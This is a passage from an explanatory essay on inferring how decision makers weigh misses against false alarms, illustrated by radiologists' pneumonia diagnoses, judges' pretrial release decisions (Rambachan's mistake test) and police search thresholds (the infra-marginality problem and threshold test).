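The advice that less skilled radiologists should diagnose more depends on the base rate. With less information, the best decision for each patient moves closer to the best decision for the average patient. Someone with c = 0.1 and no test should treat everyone where 20% of people are ill and nobody where 2% are. If only 0.5% of patients had pneumonia, then under the formula the radiologist with a skill of 0.93 should diagnose 1.0% of patients and the one with a skill of 0.76 only 0.8%. A hospital with such patients would be wrong to adopt the original advice,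 even though its radiologists' values were the same.

### What the radiologists know

Chan and colleagues estimate that 5.1% of the patients who might have had pneumonia did have it. A calculation that relies less on the model gives a range of 1.5% to 7.4%. The estimate of 6.71 depends on their assumption that the radiologists know the true figure.

According to the model, the average radiologist starts to diagnose pneumonia when its true odds are 1 to 6.71. If radiologists overestimate the odds by a factor of two, the same records imply that they consider a miss only about 3.4 times as bad as a false alarm, or about 13.4 times as bad if they underestimate the odds by as much.

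Radiologists may also misjudge their own skill, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from a difference in values. They also try assuming that every radiologist thinks a miss is 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm, and work out how skilled each one would have to believe they are. For most radiologists, some belief fits the records. Under this interpretation, less skilled radiologists tend to overrate themselves. They point out that a badly placed cutoff does the same harm whether it comes from unusual values or a mistaken belief. The difference still matters for software, because it should copy a radiologist's values but correct any mistaken belief about their skill.

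### Judges and the risk of missed court dates

Before estimating a person's values, one can check whether any values would be consistent with their decisions. Rambachan (2021), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, does this for judges in New York City who decided, between 2008 and 2013, whether to release defendants before trial. The condition here is that a defendant would fail to appear in court if released. A false alarm is detaining someone who would have appeared, and a miss is releasing someone who doesn't. As with the radiologists, the truth is unobserved when the judge acts, because no one can see whether a detained defendant would have appeared.

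Suppose a judge releases some defendants who have often missed court dates, and 40% of them fail to appear. The same judge detains some defendants with clean records, of whom at most 32% would have failed to appear. There are two possible defences of this apparent mistake. The judge may think it is worse to detain people in one group than in the other, perhaps because they are younger. Or the 32% may be too low. If nobody knows how the detained defendants would have behaved, the judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that identified exactly those who would have failed to appear.

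Rambachan proves that these defences work for almost any pattern of decisions. An observer can explain the decisions by giving the judge a different c for each kind of defendant, provided that every recorded feature of a defendant can affect the costs of errors and that detained defendants of each kind could be at least as risky as the released ones. Perfect private information will also explain the decisions if the failure rate among detained defendants could be anything up to 100%. Testing for mistakes therefore requires establishing that some recorded features don't affect the costs of errors and that the failure rate among detained defendants is below some limit short of 100%.

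To rule out different values, Rambachan uses an exclusion restriction, the assumption that some feature of a case affects a judge's beliefs about it but not how bad the judge considers each kind of error. For example, he might let c depend on a defendant's race but assume that a history of missed court dates matters only as a sign of risk. The judge then has a single c for all defendants of the same race, so any difference in how the judge treats them must come from beliefs. Rambachan suggests basing such restrictions on earlier research or on what the law allows judges to consider, and checking how the results change under different restrictions.

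To limit what the judge could have known, he relies on courts assigning judges to cases roughly at random, so that different judges see the same kinds of defendants. Suppose that out of every 100 defendants with clean records, a lenient judge releases 90, and 10 of those fail to appear. Even if the 10 detained defendants would also have failed to appear, the total would be at most 20 in 100. The same limit applies to a strict judge's defendants. If the strict judge releases 50 out of every 100, and 4 of those fail to appear, then at most 16 of the 50 detained would have failed to appear, or 32%.

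A judge who follows the best rule for some c releases only people whose risk is at most c and detains only people whose risk is at least c. For defendants who are alike in every feature that may affect the costs, this gives

highest failure rate in any released group ≤ c ≤ lowest upper bound on the failure rate in any detained group.

In the example, c would have to be at least 40% and at most 32%, which is impossible. Whatever the judge's values and private information, the judge could do better by releasing more defendants with clean records and fewer with a history of missed dates. If the highest failure rate among released groups had been 25%, the decisions would have been consistent with any c between 25% and 32%, which means the judge considered a miss about 2.1 to 3 times as bad as a false alarm. The test can therefore also give a range for the judge's values, without assuming that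 the evidence follows bell curves or any other form.

Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes. The version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* (Rambachan 2024) gives the same figure but describes the mistakes as about "misconduct risk", while the earlier draft refers to failure to appear. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* misreports the 20% as the gain in accuracy from replacing judges with algorithms.

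The true share could be higher, since judges can make mistakes that this test doesn't detect. It could also be lower if the exclusion restrictions are wrong, because the test can't distinguish a judge who misjudges risk from one who cares about a feature that Rambachan assumed doesn't affect how judges weigh errors. He found mistakes under a range of restrictions, which makes it less likely that wrong restrictions explain the result but doesn't rule it out.

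### Judges who respond too weakly to risk

Rambachan also found that the judges erred by underreacting to risk, meaning that their beliefs about risk differ less between low-risk and high-risk defendants than the true risks do. For example, if the odds of failing to appear are 16 times as high in one group as in another, a judge who underreacts might act as if they were only 4 times as high.

The data reveal this relative error but not the overall level of the judge's beliefs. Let δ be the odds that the judge believes in for a group, divided by the true odds. The judge starts to detain people when the believed odds reach c/(1 − c), which means that the true odds are

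[c/(1 − c)]/δ.

If two groups have the same c, dividing one group's true odds by the other's cancels c and leaves the ratio of their δs. A judge who doubles everyone's odds has the same δ for both groups, so the ratio is 1 and the comparison doesn't reveal the error, just as comparing clinics didn't reveal Bell's constant overestimate.

Underreaction also makes it misleading to describe a judge by a single threshold on true risk. Judges who underreact underestimate the riskiest defendants relative to the safest, so they seem tolerant of misses with risky defendants and strict with safe ones. An estimate of c from one group would therefore be wrong for the other, even though the judge's values were the same for both.

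In the draft, Rambachan compared the judges with an algorithm, using a cautious measure of outcomes that combines missed court dates and detentions. Replacing judges' decisions only where he had found mistakes, among the defendants with the highest and lowest predicted risk, never made outcomes worse and improved them by up to 20%. Replacing judges entirely made outcomes up to 25% worse for some weightings of missed court dates and detentions. Someone still has to specify how bad each kind of error is for the algorithm to be used.

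The random assignment of judges can also reveal base rates. If one judge released everybody, the failure rate among that judge's defendants would be the base rate. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull use the assignment of judges in New York City to estimate the average risk of misconduct among white and Black defendants. They conclude that differences in risk can explain only about a third of the gap in release rates. Rambachan cautions that if no judge releases nearly everyone, estimates that extrapolate from one judge to another may depend heavily on the assumed formula.

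In criminal trials, the truth may remain unknown whichever way the court decides. *Using a Special Regressor to Identify Type I and Type II Error* (Kanaya, 2026) is about estimating the rates of false alarms and misses, with miscarriages of justice as an example.

### Why hit rates mislead

When police officers search a car, they find out whether their suspicion was right. To test whether officers hold one group of drivers to a different standard, researchers have therefore often compared hit rates, the share of searches that find drugs, weapons or other contraband. If searches of Black drivers succeed less often than searches of white drivers, officers seem to search Black drivers on weaker grounds. The economist Gary Becker proposed this method, called the outcome test, for decisions such as lending.

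*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) shows how the outcome test can fail. Suppose that white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, that Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance, and that officers can tell which drivers have the higher chance. If officers search everyone with at least a 10% chance, they will find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of Black drivers. The outcome test suggests discrimination against Black drivers, even though officers apply the same threshold to everyone.

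The hit rate is the average probability among everyone searched, whereas the threshold is the probability for a person whom officers are only just willing to search. People well above the threshold raise the average, so the hit rate alone doesn't show where the threshold is. Economists call this the infra-marginality problem.

A changed base rate can cause the same problem. In the three-result example, when the base rate is 20%, the doctor treats 420 of 1,000 people, and 180 of them (43%) are ill. When the base rate is 2%, the doctor treats 61 of 1,000, and 12 of them (20%) are ill. Although c is 0.1 in both cases and the doctor requires stronger evidence at the lower base rate, the outcome test would wrongly suggest that the doctor is much readier to treat there.

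### Fitting thresholds and risks together

Simoiu and colleagues propose a threshold test, which simultaneously estimates the threshold and how risk varies within each group. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014. Officers searched 4.1% of the drivers, and 29% of the searches found contraband.

In the model, an officer who stops a driver estimates the probability, p, that the driver has contraband. For each race and department, these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 defined by its average and spread. The officer searches if p is at least a threshold t, and the search finds contraband with probability p. The share of drivers searched is the area under the curve to the right of t, and the hit rate is the average p among those drivers.

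For each combination of race and department there are three unknowns (the average, the spread and the threshold) but only two observed numbers, the search rate and the hit rate. With four racial groups and 100 departments, this makes 1,200 unknowns and 800 observations. Simoiu and colleagues close the gap by assuming that the average and spread each combine one effect for race and one for the department:

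logit(average) = race effect + department effect,

log(spread parameter) = race effect + department effect.

This reduces the number of unknowns to 606. The thresholds can still differ by race and department, but the model pulls estimates for departments with few stops towards the statewide average for each race.

| Drivers | Share searched | Hit rate | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
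| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

Searches of white and Black drivers found contraband at similar rates, but the estimated threshold for searching Black drivers was less than half that for white drivers. If officers' beliefs are accurate, they act as if failing to search a driver with contraband were about 5.7 times as bad as searching an innocent one when the driver is white, and about 13 times as bad when the driver is Black.

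The outcome test and the threshold test give opposite results in Raleigh. Police there searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband in 16% and 13% of these searches. The lower hit rate for white drivers indicates discrimination against them under the outcome test. The threshold test indicates discrimination against Black drivers, because it estimates that officers searched them above a 6% chance of carrying contraband, compared with 9% for white drivers. In the threshold test's model, Black drivers had a higher hit rate despite the lower threshold because the share of drivers with more than a 20% chance of carrying contraband was four times as high among them as among white drivers.

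Simoiu and colleagues give several reasons to trust the threshold test in Raleigh. The best is that searches prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband were three times as common in stops of Black drivers, and such searches succeed 52% of the time statewide. They also note that the outcome test's conclusion conflicts with earlier research on traffic stops, but this is a weaker reason because that research could be wrong about Raleigh.

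### Questionable assumptions in the threshold test

The result for Raleigh depends on other departments, because Raleigh's own search and hit rates can't determine the three unknowns for each race. The model assumes that race shifts the average and the spread in the same way everywhere, so Raleigh's estimated thresholds could be wrong if it is unusual in this respect. The model's fit gives no warning of a problem, since it reproduces the observed rates well, with a typical error of 0.1 percentage points for search rates and 2.9 for hit rates. Rambachan avoids assuming a particular form for what decision makers know, but obtains only ranges as a result.

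The model also gives all officers in a department the same threshold for drivers of the same race. The researchers tested this by simulating data in which thresholds varied randomly from stop to stop, with a standard deviation of up to 5 percentage points, and the gap between groups remained. It also remained when they analyzed the data separately by year, time of day, and the driver's age and gender. When they compared days of the week or seasons instead of races, the test correctly found little difference.

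Variation that correlates with race is a bigger threat than random variation. Simoiu and colleagues acknowledge that searches may take officers less time in heavily policed neighborhoods, which could justify a lower search threshold there. Officers may also suspect more serious crimes when they search Black and Hispanic drivers, but the records don't include the suspected crime. In both cases, the consequences of errors would differ for reasons other than race.

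False beliefs could produce the same gap. An officer who used a 15% threshold for everyone, but overestimated the odds that a Black driver had contraband by a factor of 2.3, would search Black drivers whose true chance was 7%. The records would look the same as if the officer cared less about searching innocent Black drivers. Black drivers would face unjustified searches either way, but accurate information about hit rates might change how an officer with false beliefs behaves and not affect one with different values.

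The levels of the thresholds are also much less certain than the finding that the threshold is higher for white drivers. The researchers repeated the analysis counting only searches based on probable cause, a stricter legal standard, and leaving out those that seemed to result from a driver being on probation. The thresholds rose from 15% to 40% for white drivers, from 7% to 8% for Black drivers and from 6% to 21% for Hispanic drivers. The threshold was still highest for white drivers, but the two analyses give very different estimates of how bad officers consider a needless search.

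### Which estimates could move to another population

The studies differ in what they hold fixed.

| | Radiologists | Judges | Police officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the truth is visible | Patients without a diagnosis | Released defendants | Searched drivers |
| What has to stay the same | The base rate, for radiologists at the same place and time | The risk of each kind of defendant, across judges; the judge's c, across features that affect only beliefs | The threshold, within each race and department; the effect of race on risk, across departments |
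| Assumption about beliefs | Radiologists know the base rate and their own skill | Judges' beliefs are accurate, which the study then tests | Officers' probabilities are accurate, apart from random errors |
| Result | A cost ratio and a level of skill for each radiologist | A range for c, or evidence that no c fits | A threshold for each race and department |

The radiologists' cost ratio is the easiest to apply at another base rate, because the model separates it from their skill and from how common pneumonia is. With a ratio of 6.71, the evidence cutoff is a likelihood ratio of about 2.8 at a base rate of 5.1%, and about 7.3 at a base rate of 2%. But if the radiologists had overestimated the odds of pneumonia by a factor of two, their true c would be 23% rather than the estimated 13%. Software using the 13% estimate in the new population would then recommend treatment for many patients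 whom the radiologists would leave untreated if they knew the true odds.

For judges who pass Rambachan's test, the range for c would also be usable elsewhere, as long as their beliefs are right on average and errors do the same harm there. The range may be too wide to settle many decisions. For judges who fail the test, there is no c to reuse, and imitating their decisions would carry their underreaction into the new population. The police thresholds are the least suitable for reuse because their levels depend heavily on which searches are counted.

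None of these estimates shows whether the same person would keep the same threshold on true risk if the base rate changed, but the X-ray records might. Pneumonia is more common in winter, while a radiologist's skill probably varies little over the year, so researchers could estimate the cost ratio separately for each season. If the ratio fell every winter and rose every summer, the most likely explanation would be that radiologists adjust too little for the season, since there is no obvious reason for a missed case of pneumonia to matter less in January. A steady ratio would be evidence that they adjust enough, though they could still be overestimating or underestimating the odds by the same factor all year.
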